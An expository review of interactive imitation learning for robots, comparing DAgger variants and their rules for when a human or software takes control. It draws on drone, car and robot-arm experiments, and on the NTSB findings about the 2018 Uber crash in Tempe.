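The researchers let the pilot label the flight afterwards from slowed video. The 2012 version of the drone paper gives a replay speed of one third of real time, while the published version gives no single figure and describes a replay speed that varies with the drone's speed. At a third of normal speed, half a second of hesitation corresponds to 25 centimetres of flight and affects only one or two labels, but a minute of flight takes three minutes to label. *Comparing Human-Centric and Robot-Centric Sampling for Robot Deep Learning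 from Demonstrations* also points out that an expert who labels replayed video cannot share control during the flight, which rules out all but the simplest schedule for β.

DAgger also calls for labels in every situation the learner reaches, including the moments before it hits a tree. To avoid crashes, the researchers let the pilot take over or force an emergency landing. The dataset therefore covers only the part of each flight that the pilot considered safe, and when the pilot steps in determines which recoveries the drone can learn. Ross and colleagues argue that the guarantee still holds if a policy that stays within this safe region can be learned.

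*Efficiently Combining Human Demonstrations and Interventions for Safe Training of Autonomous Systems* (2018) objects to slow replay because the labels may still not distinguish a minor course correction from a sharp turn. Slowing the video helps the expert label when to turn, but not how sharply.

*VR-DAgger* (2026) reduces the amount of video that people have to watch. Software picks out two-second snippets in which the policy was uncertain, and the supervisor reviews these before deciding where to take over. On three manipulation tasks, collecting one run took 9.7 to 12.5 seconds, compared with 17.4 to 20.5 seconds when the supervisor watched whole runs. The method will miss mistakes the policy makes when its uncertainty is low.

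### Forty metres per failure

In the first tests, the drone flew indoors among plastic trees at 0.35 metres per second. It trained on 11 fixed arrangements with up to two obstacles each. The pilot had to step in less often after each round, and not at all after the third, but the drone was flying through the same arrangements it had trained on.

Outdoors, the researchers kept the drone on a light tether and trained it separately in a park and in a dense forest, for three rounds each.

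| | Park | Dense forest |
|---|---|---|
| Tree density | One per 12 × 12 m | One per 3 × 3 m |
| Speed | About 1 m/s | About 1.5 m/s |
| Training flights | 1 km | 1.2 km |
| Drone's distance per failure | About 50 m | About 40 m |
| The same, leaving out foliage and obstacles outside the camera's view | About 120 m | About 120 m |
| Pilot | Over 220 m without hitting a tree | About 80 m per failure |

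The drone's performance was closer to the pilot's in the dense forest, but mainly because the pilot did worse there. Most of the pilot's failures involved branches, foliage and other obstacles. The pilot hit only one tree trunk, a thin one, in about 500 metres of flight.

In the dense forest, the round-two policy did slightly worse than the round-one policy, but the round-three policy did much better. Ross and colleagues note that this fits the theory, which guarantees improvement on average over the rounds but not in every round. Chance may also have contributed, since the final 400-metre test contained only about ten failures, or one every 40 metres.

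The drone also flew 100 metres without crashing in a part of the park where it had not trained, before it reached the limit of its radio link. The flights show that a person can train a real robot this way, but not how much the corrections contributed, because the researchers did not train a behaviour clone on an equal amount of the pilot's own flying.

### Branches that nobody labelled

Ross and colleagues give several reasons why the drone had trouble with branches and bushes in the park. The pilot could not tell branches from the background. The image was only 320 by 240 pixels, so small branches often did not show up in it. The drone had also encountered few branches in training.

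Each of these causes needs a different remedy. If the image showed a branch and the pilot missed it, the label trained the drone to fly into it, and more labels from the same pilot would repeat the mistake. If the image did not show the branch, a second person standing nearby could have given the right label, but the learner could not have linked that label to anything in the image, as at the junction of two identical corridors. More flights past branches would help only if the camera showed the branches and the pilot steered around them.

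The experiment cannot separate these causes. In the dense forest the team used a newer drone with a 640 by 360 pixel camera, but the speed and the trees were different too. Ross and colleagues suggest that the sharper camera may explain why branches and leaves caused a slightly smaller share of failures in later rounds, but the drone had that camera from round one, so the camera alone cannot explain the change. The pilot still hit branches and leaves more often than trunks in the dense forest, which suggests that the expert was still one of the causes.

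Branches and leaves accounted for 32 per cent of failures, and the camera's narrow view for another 29 per cent. In a typical narrow-view failure, the drone turned to avoid one tree, then turned back when a second came into view and hit the first, which was now just outside the picture. The policy had a record of its recent commands but not of earlier images. Here the pilot did have information that the policy lacked, because a pilot can remember a tree after it leaves the screen. Ross and colleagues propose adding a short visual memory or using a camera with a wider view.

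### Labelling compared with driving

People are worse at labelling a robot's runs with corrections than at controlling the robot themselves, even with slowed video and an on-screen guide. *Comparing Human-Centric and Robot-Centric Sampling for Robot Deep Learning from Demonstrations* describes an experiment in which ten students taught a robot arm to push one object at least ten centimetres clear of its neighbours on a table. Each student gave 20 demonstrations with a game controller, then gave 40 more and, separately, labelled 40 of the robot's own runs. To label a run, they watched it at half speed and used a mouse to indicate the movement the arm should have made, while an overlay showed how large that movement was.

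Policies trained on 60 demonstrations succeeded in about 60 per cent of tests, compared with about 40 per cent for policies trained on 20 demonstrations and 40 labelled runs.

To find out why, the researchers had five of the students drive the arm and then try to reproduce their own commands in the labelling program. The correlation between the two was 0.60 for rotation and only 0.22 for extending and retracting the arm, where 1 would be a perfect match. The students' labels therefore did not reliably match what they had done in the same situation.

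Poor labels were probably not the only cause. The half-trained robot also got into positions from which it had to back up or change direction sharply, and these movements are harder to learn. On held-out data, the policies trained on labels were off by an average of 3.4 millimetres per movement, compared with 2.1 for those trained on demonstrations alone.

Inconsistent labels do not necessarily favour either DAgger or ordinary demonstrations. In a simulated grid world, the two methods still performed about equally with a flexible learner when the program supplying the labels gave random ones 30 per cent of the time. Random errors average out over enough data, but systematic errors, such as a habit of turning too hard, do not.

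The researchers also prove that DAgger can fail permanently after an unlucky start. Suppose a vehicle must choose between two roads, and its policy can learn only "always left" or "always right". The expert's correct sequence is left, left, left, but one time in four the vehicle slips onto the right-hand road, where its best option is to turn right twice more. If that happens in the only initial demonstration, the recorded commands are left, right, right. The learner then chooses "always right", and every later run adds the same three labels. If the expert had kept demonstrating instead, "left" would eventually have become the majority label. DAgger's guarantee still holds, because it compares the learner only with the best policy for the situations it visited. More initial demonstrations make this failure less likely, and a policy that can act differently on the two roads avoids it.

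In the student experiment, people gave ordinary demonstrations, driving as well as they could. Laskey and colleagues had people demonstrate recoveries with DART, but did not have them label the robot's runs. Neither experiment shows whether a person teaches recovery better by labelling the robot's mistakes or by driving out of similar ones.

### Learning from the absence of a takeover

If people give better commands when driving the robot than when labeling its actions afterward, engineers can let them take the controls, as in HG-DAgger. But HG-DAgger trains only on the commands people give while driving. It discards everything the robot did before a takeover, even though the person was watching and chose not to intervene.

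Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Interventions*, make use of that choice. Their method, Expert Intervention Learning, assumes that some behaviour is good enough for the person to leave alone, and that the person takes over as soon as the robot's behaviour falls short of it. Suppose someone lets the corridor robot drive for 200 decisions, then steers it away from a wall for 20. With a window of 15 decisions, the software sorts the run as follows:

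- Decisions 1 to 185 were good enough.
- Decisions 186 to 200 were bad, because they led to the takeover.
- Decisions 201 to 220 are corrections to copy.

The learner has a function C(s, a) that gives every action a cost, and it always picks the action with the lowest cost. Training tries to satisfy three conditions, where B is a fixed threshold and a* is the person's action:

C(s, a) ≤ B for good-enough decisions

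C(s, a) > B for bad decisions

C(s, a*) < C(s, a′) for corrections, where a′ is any other action

The penalty for breaking a condition is how far the costs are from meeting it. The costs of good-enough decisions only have to stay below the threshold, so the learner can still find better ones. The engineers retrain on all the data after each round, as in DAgger, and a similar no-regret guarantee applies. The guarantee also covers a version in which the person can't make corrections and has only an emergency stop button.

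The first two conditions matter because a robot can copy every correction perfectly and still need correcting. For example, it may drift to the wall, turn back exactly as the person did, and drift again. The corrections cover only the turn back, so the robot's error on them is zero even though it keeps drifting.

In *Expert Intervention Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021), a person trained a one-tenth scale car to take a sharp right turn, with 24 short runs for each method. The table shows how many decisions each method needed before the car consistently avoided collisions, and how jerkily the final policy steered.

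| Method | Decisions made by the person | All decisions | Jerkiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | Not achieved in 1,680 | Not achieved in 1,680 | 0.0090 |
| HG-DAgger | 223 | 560 | 0.0217 |
| Expert Intervention Learning | 311 | 1,120 | 0.0135 |
| Person driving | – | – | 0.0114 |

HG-DAgger learned to avoid collisions with half as much total driving, but most of its data came from abrupt recoveries, and its final policy weaved. Expert Intervention Learning also learned from the smooth stretches where the person did not intervene, and it steered almost as smoothly as the person did. The test involved only one person and one corner, so the result is encouraging but not conclusive.

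Spencer and colleagues also varied how readily a simulated expert took over. An expert who stepped in at the slightest error used many labels and kept the learner from making instructive mistakes, while one who rarely stepped in taught it almost nothing. In a separate racing simulation, the expert program gave very different scores to situations that looked alike, so it took over inconsistently. The learner improved quickly at first and then plateaued.

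### When the person looks away

Expert Intervention Learning treats inaction as approval, which makes sense only if the person is watching. Suppose the person supervising the corridor robot looks at a phone for three seconds while the robot drifts towards the wall. The robot makes 30 bad decisions before the takeover, but the window marks only the last 15 as bad, so the first 15, where the drift began, are labelled good enough. A longer window would fix this case but would mark good decisions as bad whenever the person reacted promptly.

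In the car experiment, the window covered about three metres of driving, which usually took much longer than the driver's reaction time, so ordinary delays did little harm. Spencer and colleagues acknowledge that the person still has to stay alert. *Fighting Failures with FIRE* (2020) makes the same point about learning from takeovers in general, and adds that nobody can predict how many corrections the person will have to give.

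In *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026) studied late takeovers. If the person steps in just before a robot hits a tree, the robot learns to avoid the tree but may not learn to stay on its path. While collecting data, they saw that the expert sometimes did not react in time, and sometimes noticed a small mistake but waited to see whether the robot would recover. Some takeovers came too late to prevent a crash.

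Their method asks the expert, after the fact, roughly how much error they tolerated before taking over. A stretch of driving must have contained more error than the expert tolerated at the time if it triggered a takeover, and no more than that if it did not. So if the expert's tolerance was at least as high during a stretch that triggered a takeover as during one that did not, the stretch with the takeover must have been worse. From many such comparisons, the software learns a cost for each action, which it uses to identify the decisions within a long window that were to blame. The policy then learns to copy the corrections and to keep this cost low everywhere.

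In simulated driving and on a simulated humanoid, the method led to fewer crashes than methods that ignored delay. The person must be able to judge afterwards how inattentive they were, though a rough estimate is enough.

### Why people step in

Expert Intervention Learning uses the timing of a takeover but does not model what prompted it. *MILE* (Korkmaz and Bıyık, 2025) models the person's decision to intervene. In the paper's example, a household robot is moving quickly towards a jar at the edge of a counter. A person is more likely to step in if the jar is glass than if it is plastic, because the likely outcome is worse. The decision also depends on what the person expects the robot to do, since they have to act before it does.

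Let Q(s, a) measure how good an action is. If a is what the person would do and a′ is what they expect from the robot, the chance of a takeover is

Φ(Q(s, a) − E[Q(s, a′)] − c)

where E is the average over the actions they think the robot might take, c is the effort of taking over, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. Suppose c is 3. Beside a stairwell, the person's own action might be 4 points better than what they expect from the robot, which gives a takeover probability of Φ(1), or 84 per cent. In the middle of a wide corridor the difference might be half a point, and the probability falls to 0.6 per cent.

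The engineers do not know Q. MILE gets round this by assuming that people choose better actions more often, in proportion to the exponential of Q. It follows that

Q(s, a) − Q(s, a′) = ln π_h(a | s) − ln π_h(a′ | s)

where π_h is the person's own policy. The software trains one network to represent that policy and a second to represent the person's expectations of the robot. Half of the loss measures how well the two networks together predict when the person takes over, and the other half how well the first predicts the person's commands. The first network then becomes the robot's policy. If the person does nothing, training raises the probability of the action they expected from the robot relative to the one they would have taken.

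A person used MILE to teach a real robot arm to fit an eight-sided block through a matching hole. The initial policy could not do the task, but after 12 supervised runs the robot succeeded 80 per cent of the time. Three other methods for learning from takeovers, including HG-DAgger, made little progress with the same amount of supervision. MILE also matched or beat the alternatives on four simulated tasks, but it had an advantage there because the simulated person took over according to MILE's own formula.

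A study with ten people tested the formula more directly. Each participant first watched three runs to learn what the robot could do. Participants then took over from the robot about 30 to 40 per cent of the time. MILE predicted their takeovers better than an ordinary neural network, and better than always predicting that they would not take over.

That preparation matters because MILE assumes the person can predict the robot accurately. Someone who has watched twenty clean trips may expect another and not touch the joystick when the robot makes a mistake. The software will then treat this as evidence that the mistake was nearly as good as the right action. The formula also uses only information about the present situation. Korkmaz and Bıyık point out both limitations and note that people may wait for a robot to fail in a recoverable way before they intervene.

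Evidence published in November 2026 suggests that people judge robots by their progress over time. In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) recorded eight people supervising simulated robot arms on three tasks, for a total of about 200,000 decisions. They used a separately trained program to score each action and situation. The robot's latest action scored about the same whether or not the person took over, but takeovers tended to follow a stretch in which the robot had stopped making progress or was losing ground.

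The researchers then built a simulated person who is more likely to step in when the situation has not improved enough over the last k decisions. They used it to rank six learning methods and got exactly the same ranking as with real people. Simulated people who reacted to a single bad action, or at random, gave less accurate rankings. The comparison did not include MILE's formula, and the researchers had tuned k on data from real people.

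They also found that people's corrections were worse than their ordinary demonstrations. Some corrections pulled the robot towards a different way of doing the task, such as grasping an object from the other side. In a corridor, the equivalent would be a person steering the robot to the right of a trolley that it was about to pass safely on the left.

These findings weaken the assumption that a robot must be doing well when the person does not intervene. A robot can make a poor decision that does not slow it down at first, and the person may not react until later. It is uncertain how far this applies to navigation, because a simulated arm that stalls does no harm. A drone flying at 1.5 metres per second towards a tree three metres away will hit it in two seconds, so its pilot cannot wait to see whether it recovers.

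## Who holds the controls while the robot is learning

DAgger works because the learner drives into situations that a good driver avoids, and on a real robot some of those situations end in a crash. In round two of the corridor example, the robot hit the wall on all five trips. A small robot moving at half a metre per second might only be scratched, but a car or a drone would be damaged more seriously. A person or a program has to take control before the learner crashes, but late enough that the learner still makes the mistakes it needs to learn from.

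A *gate* is the rule that determines who controls the robot at a given moment. If the learner rarely drives, the data look like ordinary demonstrations and the weakness of behaviour cloning returns, but letting it drive too often exposes the robot and anyone nearby to the learner's mistakes. *EnsembleDAgger* (Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer, 2018) aims to let the learner make as many decisions as possible while limiting the probability of failure.

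### Random switching

The original DAgger gives the expert control of each decision with probability β, and otherwise the learner decides. This random choice does not depend on what the learner is about to do, so, as Menda and colleagues point out, even a highly unsafe command has a 1 − β chance of reaching the motors. Suppose the learner would steer off a ledge at any of 20 decisions in a row. With β = 0.85, the expert has a 4 per cent chance (0.85²⁰) of making all 20. Even with β = 0.99, the learner has an 18 per cent chance of making at least one of them.

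In *HG-DAgger*, Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) doubt that every task has a value of β that is both safe enough and good for learning. Engineers could find out only by testing several values on the robot, with a half-trained policy in partial control each time. Switching between the expert and the policy can also make the robot unstable, even if each is stable alone, and pilots who notice they have only partial control tend to overcorrect.

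### A person decides when to take over

In HG-DAgger (human-gated DAgger), the person watching the robot decides who has control. They take over when they judge that the robot is in an unsafe situation and keep control until they choose to hand it back.

Besides supplying training data, the takeovers show how uncertain the learner was when the person lost trust in it. The learner is an *ensemble*, a group of neural networks that all learn the same task. The networks tend to give similar commands in familiar situations and different ones in unfamiliar situations. Kelly and colleagues call the size of this spread *doubt*. If v₁ and v₂ are the variances of the networks' steering and speed commands, then

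doubt = √(v₁² + v₂²)

The computer logs the doubt at every takeover and sets the threshold to the mean of the last quarter of the log. After 40 takeovers, for example, the threshold is the mean of the last 10 values, which come from the policies closest to the final one.

Kelly and colleagues compared HG-DAgger with DAgger and further cloning on a simulated two-lane road with a stationary car about every 30 metres. Each method started from a policy cloned from 10,000 human commands and received up to 2,000 more in each of five rounds. HG-DAgger learned faster and more steadily than the other two. DAgger became erratic in the later rounds, when the learner had more control. The researchers suspect that the person's labels got worse as the car responded to them less.

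They then started the finished policy from similar positions with doubt above or below the threshold. Per kilometre, the car had 0.6 collisions and left the road 0.6 times from the low-doubt positions, compared with 7.5 collisions and 12.1 road departures from the high-doubt positions. The threshold did not control the car in these tests, but Kelly and colleagues suggest using it to decide when a trained policy should hand over to a more cautious controller.

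Kelly and colleagues also tried HG-DAgger on a real car with simulated obstacles. A safety driver monitored the car while a second person acted as the expert, using an extra steering wheel and pedals. The cloned policy had one collision and left the road six times in about a kilometre. DAgger had one collision and left the road once over a similar distance, and HG-DAgger had no collisions and stayed on the road. They caution that there was too little driving to draw firm conclusions.

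Kelly and colleagues say in a footnote that HG-DAgger does not suit tasks where the expert cannot quickly recognise an unsafe situation and react.

### Predicting disagreement

Zhang and Cho (2016), in *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, replaced the watching person with a classifier, a program that sorts situations into "safe" and "unsafe". Their method is called SafeDAgger. To train the classifier, they compared the learner's commands with the expert's on recorded driving. A situation counted as safe if

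(learner's steering − expert's steering)² ≤ 0.0025

The rule allowed a gap of 0.05, which is a fortieth of the full steering range of −1 to 1. At first, about 78 per cent of the training examples met this rule.

During a run, the learner drives while the classifier's output is "safe". Otherwise the expert drives, and those situations go into the dataset with the expert's commands. After each round, the engineers retrain both the learner and the classifier. The classifier predicts safety without the expert's command, so the expert does not have to label every decision.

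The test used TORCS, a racing simulator, with seven tracks for training and three others for testing. The learner received a camera image, while the expert was a program given the positions of the other cars. A cloned policy drove the test tracks perfectly when the classifier could hand control to the expert, which drove 7 per cent of the time on empty roads and 11 per cent in traffic. After three rounds of SafeDAgger, the learner drove perfectly without the expert. Ordinary DAgger, trained on the same number of examples chosen at random from a much larger set, improved more slowly.

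Zhang and Cho also trained a classifier to predict disagreement one second ahead and found a similar trend. A person would need that kind of warning, though a car at 45 miles per hour travels 20 metres in that time.

### Using the spread of the learner's predictions

Menda and colleagues object to using the same limit on disagreement everywhere, because it would be either too strict in the middle of a wide hall or too loose beside a wall.

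Their first alternative, in *DropoutDAgger* (Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer, 2017), makes the network produce several commands for the same situation. Each time, software switches off a different random part of the network, a technique called dropout. The gate then counts how many of these N commands fall within a distance τ of the expert's. The learner acts if

(number of commands within τ) / N ≥ p

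where the engineers choose p. In one experiment, p was 0.6, so with ten commands at least six had to be close to the expert's. If the commands are widely scattered, the expert keeps control even if their average happens to match the expert's command.

In HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, DropoutDAgger kept the combined score of learner and expert as high as when the expert acted alone. Random mixing and a gate based only on agreement both lowered it. In a second test, a simulated car with noisy lidar had to leave a room 100 metres square through a 20-metre exit. DropoutDAgger collected its data safely and produced the best learner. The agreement gate also collected data safely, but produced a worse learner.

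*EnsembleDAgger* gets the spread from an ensemble. The learner acts only if it meets both of these conditions:

(ā − a*)² ≤ τ

σ² ≤ χ

Here ā is the average of the networks' commands, σ² is their variance, and a* is the expert's command. The first condition limits how far ā can be from a*, and the second limits the networks' uncertainty, as measured by σ².

Menda and colleagues compared the two conditions on a simulated pendulum that the learner had to balance. They adjusted both so that each let the learner act in the same share of all possible situations. These situations lay close to the training data under the limit on doubt, but were scattered and often dangerous under the limit on disagreement. In unfamiliar places, the learner's command sometimes matched the expert's by chance. A corridor robot that always steers straight ahead will likewise agree with the expert wherever straight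 ahead is correct, even in a part of the building it has never visited.

On HalfCheetah, the doubt condition alone produced better learners than the agreement condition alone when both lowered the combined score by the same amount. Using both conditions together was more cautious than using either one alone.

The agreement checks in both methods need the expert's command even while the learner drives. A planner can supply that easily, but a person would again have to move a joystick that has no effect, which produces poor labels. Using only the doubt condition avoids this problem.

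Doubt can also be low in dangerous places. Menda and colleagues assume that experts keep away from failure, so unfamiliar places are the risky ones. They acknowledge that this fails at bottlenecks, where the expert often has to pass close to danger. If the corridor ended in a narrow doorway, every demonstration would go through it, so the networks' outputs would agree closely and the gate would let the learner drive where it had the least room for error.

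### Fewer, longer takeovers

SafeDAgger's classifier can hand control back as soon as it predicts agreement, then take it away again a moment later. Each switch takes up a person's time. They have to stop what they are doing, take the controls and work out what is happening. Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *LazyDAgger*, write the burden on the expert as

B = L × C + D

where C is the number of switches in either direction, L is the time one switch takes, and D is the number of commands the expert gives, with time measured in commands. Suppose each switch takes a person five seconds. At the corridor robot's ten decisions a second, L is 50. Ten takeovers of two commands each involve 20 switches and cost 102 seconds. Two takeovers of ten commands each provide the same number of commands for 22 seconds.

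LazyDAgger therefore sets a stricter condition for returning control to the learner than for taking it away. The expert takes over when SafeDAgger's classifier predicts a large disagreement between the two. Once the expert is driving, software can compare the expert's actual commands with the learner's, and it returns control only when the difference falls below a lower threshold. Thermostats use the same method to keep a heater from repeatedly switching on and off. LazyDAgger also adds noise to the expert's commands, as DART does.

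LazyDAgger reduced switches of control between robot and human by 79, 56 and 46 per cent compared with SafeDAgger on three simulated robots, and its learners performed at least as well. Hoque and colleagues also tested the two gates on a real robot that had to smooth, align and fold a cloth. The policy was fixed during this test, and a person helped whenever the gate triggered. The table gives totals over ten attempts.

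| | Successes | Switches | Human commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 0 | – | – |
| SafeDAgger's gate | 2 | 53 | 34 |
| LazyDAgger's gate | 8 | 21 | 43 |

Both of LazyDAgger's failures happened because the classifier did not transfer control to the expert when the policy's action was far from what the expert would have done. The same fault caused three of SafeDAgger's eight failures. A better rule for returning control to the robot does not help in these cases, because the expert never received control.

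The method also assumes that the robot can pause while it waits. A cloth will stay where it is, and a wheeled robot in an empty corridor can usually stop. But a delivery robot that kept moving at 2 metres per second would cover 10 metres during a five-second switch.

### Estimating the chance of failure

Some of the same researchers addressed the bottleneck problem in *ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021). Their gate calls the expert if the networks in an ensemble disagree too much or if the robot seems unlikely to complete its task.

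For the second condition, another network learns a function Q(s, a), which estimates the chance of reaching the goal if the robot takes action a and the learner then continues. Its training target is 1 if the robot is already at the goal. Otherwise it is γ times the network's own estimate for the next situation, where γ is slightly below 1. Then

risk = 1 − Q(s, a)

The factor γ makes success count for less the further away it is. If γ were 0.99, a robot certain to succeed after 200 more decisions would have a Q of about 0.13 and a risk of 0.87. On long routes, γ would have to be much closer to 1, or the gate would measure a high risk just because the goal is far away.

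ThriftyDAgger sets its own thresholds from a budget. The experiments used a budget of 1 per cent, so only 1 per cent of previously visited situations exceeded each threshold. The expert hands control back when their commands are close to the learner's and the risk has fallen below its median.

The researchers tested the gates on a simulated arm that had to pick up a ring and thread it over a cylinder. The table gives the average number of takeovers and human commands per successful training run, and then the trained policy's results with and without help.

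| Method | Takeovers | Human commands | Success alone | Success with help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | – | – | 24 of 100 | – |
| SafeDAgger | 3.9 | 19.8 | 24 of 100 | 17 of 20 |
| LazyDAgger | 1.5 | 13.2 | 48 of 100 | 11 of 20 |
| HG-DAgger | 1.5 | 20.3 | 57 of 100 | 20 of 20 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 0.9 | 43.6 | 73 of 100 | 20 of 20 |

ThriftyDAgger produced the best policy, but it used more than twice as many human commands as any of the others. The extra data probably contributed but do not explain the whole result, because a version without the novelty condition used 35.1 human commands per run and its policy succeeded only 49 times in 100. By these figures, ThriftyDAgger takes less of a person's time than SafeDAgger if handing control over and back takes longer than giving about 8 commands, and less than LazyDAgger if it takes longer than giving about 52.

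A second test used a surgical robot that threaded a cable around four pegs. The ThriftyDAgger policy succeeded in 12 of 15 attempts and the HG-DAgger policy in 10, a difference too small to rank them.

The budget controls how often the robot asks for help, which can be hazardous because a robot with a poor policy may be in danger far more than 1 per cent of the time. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, say more generally that fewer interventions may save money, but withholding help the robot needs can make it less safe.

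### A tube around the expert's runs

*TubeDAgger* (Lemmel, Kranzl and colleagues, October 2025) bases its gate on where the expert goes. The expert is run many times from slightly different starting points. For each moment of the run, software computes a region that should contain every state the expert can reach, with a chosen level of confidence. Together, the regions form a tube over time.

At time t, let cₜ be the centre of the tube and rₜ its radius, and let Aₜ be a matrix that rescales the region into a ball. For the robot's current state sₜ, the expert takes over if

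‖Aₜ(sₜ − cₜ)‖ > β₊rₜ

and hands back control when the same distance falls below β₋rₜ. (These two numbers are fractions of the radius and have nothing to do with DAgger's β.) In a simple navigation test, β₊ was 0.7 and β₋ was 0.2. If the tube extended 10 centimetres to either side of the corridor's centre line, the expert would take over 7 centimetres out and hand back control 2 centimetres out. Inside the tube, the learner may steer differently from the expert.

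In that test, an agent had to reach a goal without hitting the walls, and the combined reward of learner and expert stayed high throughout training. Lemmel and colleagues then compared TubeDAgger with LazyDAgger on four standard simulated control tasks. The TubeDAgger learners scored lower on two, higher on one and the same on the fourth. TubeDAgger needed fewer switches on all four, but how many fewer is uncertain because the paper gives two different sets of counts. For a four-legged walker, one set has 187 switches for TubeDAgger and 242 for LazyDAgger, while the other has 10 and 172.

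The tube also depends on timing. If the corridor robot stops for five seconds to let someone pass, it falls 2.5 metres behind the expert's usual position, and the gate may bring in the expert even though nothing is wrong. Lemmel and colleagues list the need to match each state to the right moment as a limitation. A very narrow tube turns the method into behaviour cloning, and a very wide one ends training before the learner is good enough.

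Building the tube takes many expert runs, which the software requested in batches of 512. A program can supply these easily, but a person taking 40 seconds per run would need more than five and a half hours to complete one batch.

The table below compares the gates. The numbers of commands come from the ring task.

| Gate | Who decides | What triggers a takeover | Expert time |
|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | Person | Their own judgement of danger | Constant watching, plus 20.3 commands per run |
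| SafeDAgger | Software | Predicted disagreement with the expert | 19.8 commands per run, in many short takeovers |
| DropoutDAgger | Software | Too few sampled commands close to the expert's | A command at every decision |
| EnsembleDAgger | Software | Disagreement with the expert or among the networks | A command at every decision |
| LazyDAgger | Software | Predicted disagreement, with a stricter rule for handing back | 13.2 commands per run |
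| ThriftyDAgger | Software | Disagreement among the networks or a high estimated risk | 43.6 commands per run, in few takeovers |
| TubeDAgger | Software | Distance from the expert's usual states | Many complete runs in advance, then takeovers |

### Agreement and safety

A gate based on agreement counts the robot's action as safe only if it agrees with the expert's command. If the robot is about to pass a trolley on the left and the expert would pass on the right, the gate takes control away from the robot, although both routes are fine. This wastes the expert's time but does no damage.

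The opposite error is more serious. The planner described earlier works from a fixed floor plan and takes every blind corner at full speed. A learner that copies it perfectly will always agree with it, so an agreement gate will never intervene, even when someone is standing behind the corner.

Suppose instead that the planner knows where everyone is and slows down when someone is there. A gate that compares the planner's command with the learner's will detect the difference and hand over to the planner. SafeDAgger's classifier probably will not detect it, because its input comes from the learner's network and so it has the same blind spot as the policy it checks. The gate that compares commands also stops working once training ends, because the planner is no longer there to supply one.

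The harm from a robot's disagreement with the expert depends on how well the robot can recover, u. Agreement gates limit the size of the disagreement but do not measure its consequences. ThriftyDAgger comes closer because it estimates the robot's chance of success, but that estimate depends on how success is defined. In *IndustryNav*, a robot could reach its goal even after hitting things. A risk estimate trained to count reaching the goal as success would therefore treat many collisions as harmless.

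TubeDAgger also guarantees safety only relative to the expert. Lemmel and colleagues show that if the learner's tube fits inside the expert's, the learner is as safe as the expert with a stated probability. If the expert regularly passes too close to a stairwell, the expert's tube includes that route. The experiments used a confidence setting of 80 per cent, which would be low for a robot that works around people.

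Most of the experiments measured safety only indirectly. Menda and colleagues acknowledge that HalfCheetah has no strict notion of safety, so they used the combined score of learner and expert as a stand-in. The tests on real robots involved cloth, cable and a car avoiding simulated obstacles. These tests show that the gates can reduce task failures, but not how often a gate would miss a person in a robot's path.

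### Networks that are wrong together

When the networks in an ensemble agree, they may all be wrong. Suppose the ensemble has K networks whose commands are a₁ to a_K, with average ā and variance σ². If a* is the right command, the average squared error of the networks is

(1/K) Σ (aₖ − a*)² = (ā − a*)² + σ²

The doubt condition measures only σ², the last term. If the right command is to turn at 20 degrees per second and five networks output 0, 1, 0, −1 and 0, the variance is just 0.4. A gate based on doubt would therefore leave the robot in control, even though the average squared error is 400.4.

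This can easily happen when the labels are wrong, because all the networks learn from the same expert. If the pilot in the woodland experiment had overlooked one kind of branch on every flight, each network would have learned to fly straight at it, and adding more networks would not have helped.

*EnsembleDAgger*'s limit on disagreement offers some protection when the learner makes the error and the expert knows the right command. But if the learner got the error from the expert, it passes both conditions.

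### When the supervisor is not watching

HG-DAgger avoids these problems only if the person keeps watching. In *ThriftyDAgger*, ten people each supervised three simulated robots on the ring task. With HG-DAgger, they had to watch all three and decide when to step in. With the other gates, they played a memory card game until a robot requested help. The table gives averages for a session of 350 time steps.

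| Gate | Tasks completed | Takeovers | Human commands | Card pairs found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | 5.1 | 10.6 | 198 | – |
| SafeDAgger | 3.0 | 22.1 | 234 | 17.7 |
| LazyDAgger | 5.1 | 10.0 | 220 | 20.9 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 9.2 | 7.9 | 179 | 33.0 |

People who only watched the robots completed no more tasks than people who played cards while LazyDAgger's gate monitored the robots. Participants also reported more frustration and mental effort with HG-DAgger and SafeDAgger than with the other two methods. Hoque and colleagues suggest that monitoring several robots at once was difficult and that SafeDAgger's frequent interruptions were annoying. The study measured output and workload, but not how quickly people noticed a fault. Its robots stood idle while they waited for help, which a moving car may not be able to do.

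The best-documented failure of a human supervisor happened during road testing in Tempe, Arizona, on the evening of 18 March 2018, when an Uber test car killed a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle across a road. Like the person in HG-DAgger, the car's operator had to watch an unfinished system and take over when it went wrong. The car was not learning by DAgger, though, so the crash is evidence about human supervision in general.

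The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, gives the timings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car had been driving itself for about 19 minutes and was on its second lap of a set route. Its sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software never correctly identified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. The software was designed not to brake in an emergency to reduce the force of a crash, and relied on the operator instead. The operator was looking down towards her phone until about one second before impact, and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it. The car hit the woman at 39 miles per hour.

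The car approached at 45 miles per hour, a speed at which it would cover more than 110 metres in 5.6 seconds but only 20 in one second. Braking hard at 7 metres per second per second, it would need about 29 metres to stop even if the operator reacted instantly, so by the time she looked up, it was too late to stop. The NTSB found that an attentive operator would probably have had enough time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

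The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system. It called her long distraction a typical effect of *automation complacency*, the tendency to pay less attention to a machine that usually works. It also criticised Uber for not overseeing its operators effectively or guarding against complacency. The company had switched off the Volvo's own collision warning and automatic braking without fully replacing them. Fortune (2019) reported that Uber had also cut its safety drivers to one per car less than five months before the crash.

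Complacency is a particular problem when a person decides when to take over from the robot. As the learner improves, it needs fewer takeovers, so the person may watch for longer stretches with nothing to do. Expert Intervention Learning would make the problem worse because it treats the supervisor's inaction as approval. If the Tempe drive had been a training run, the software would have labelled most of the approach to the pedestrian as good enough.

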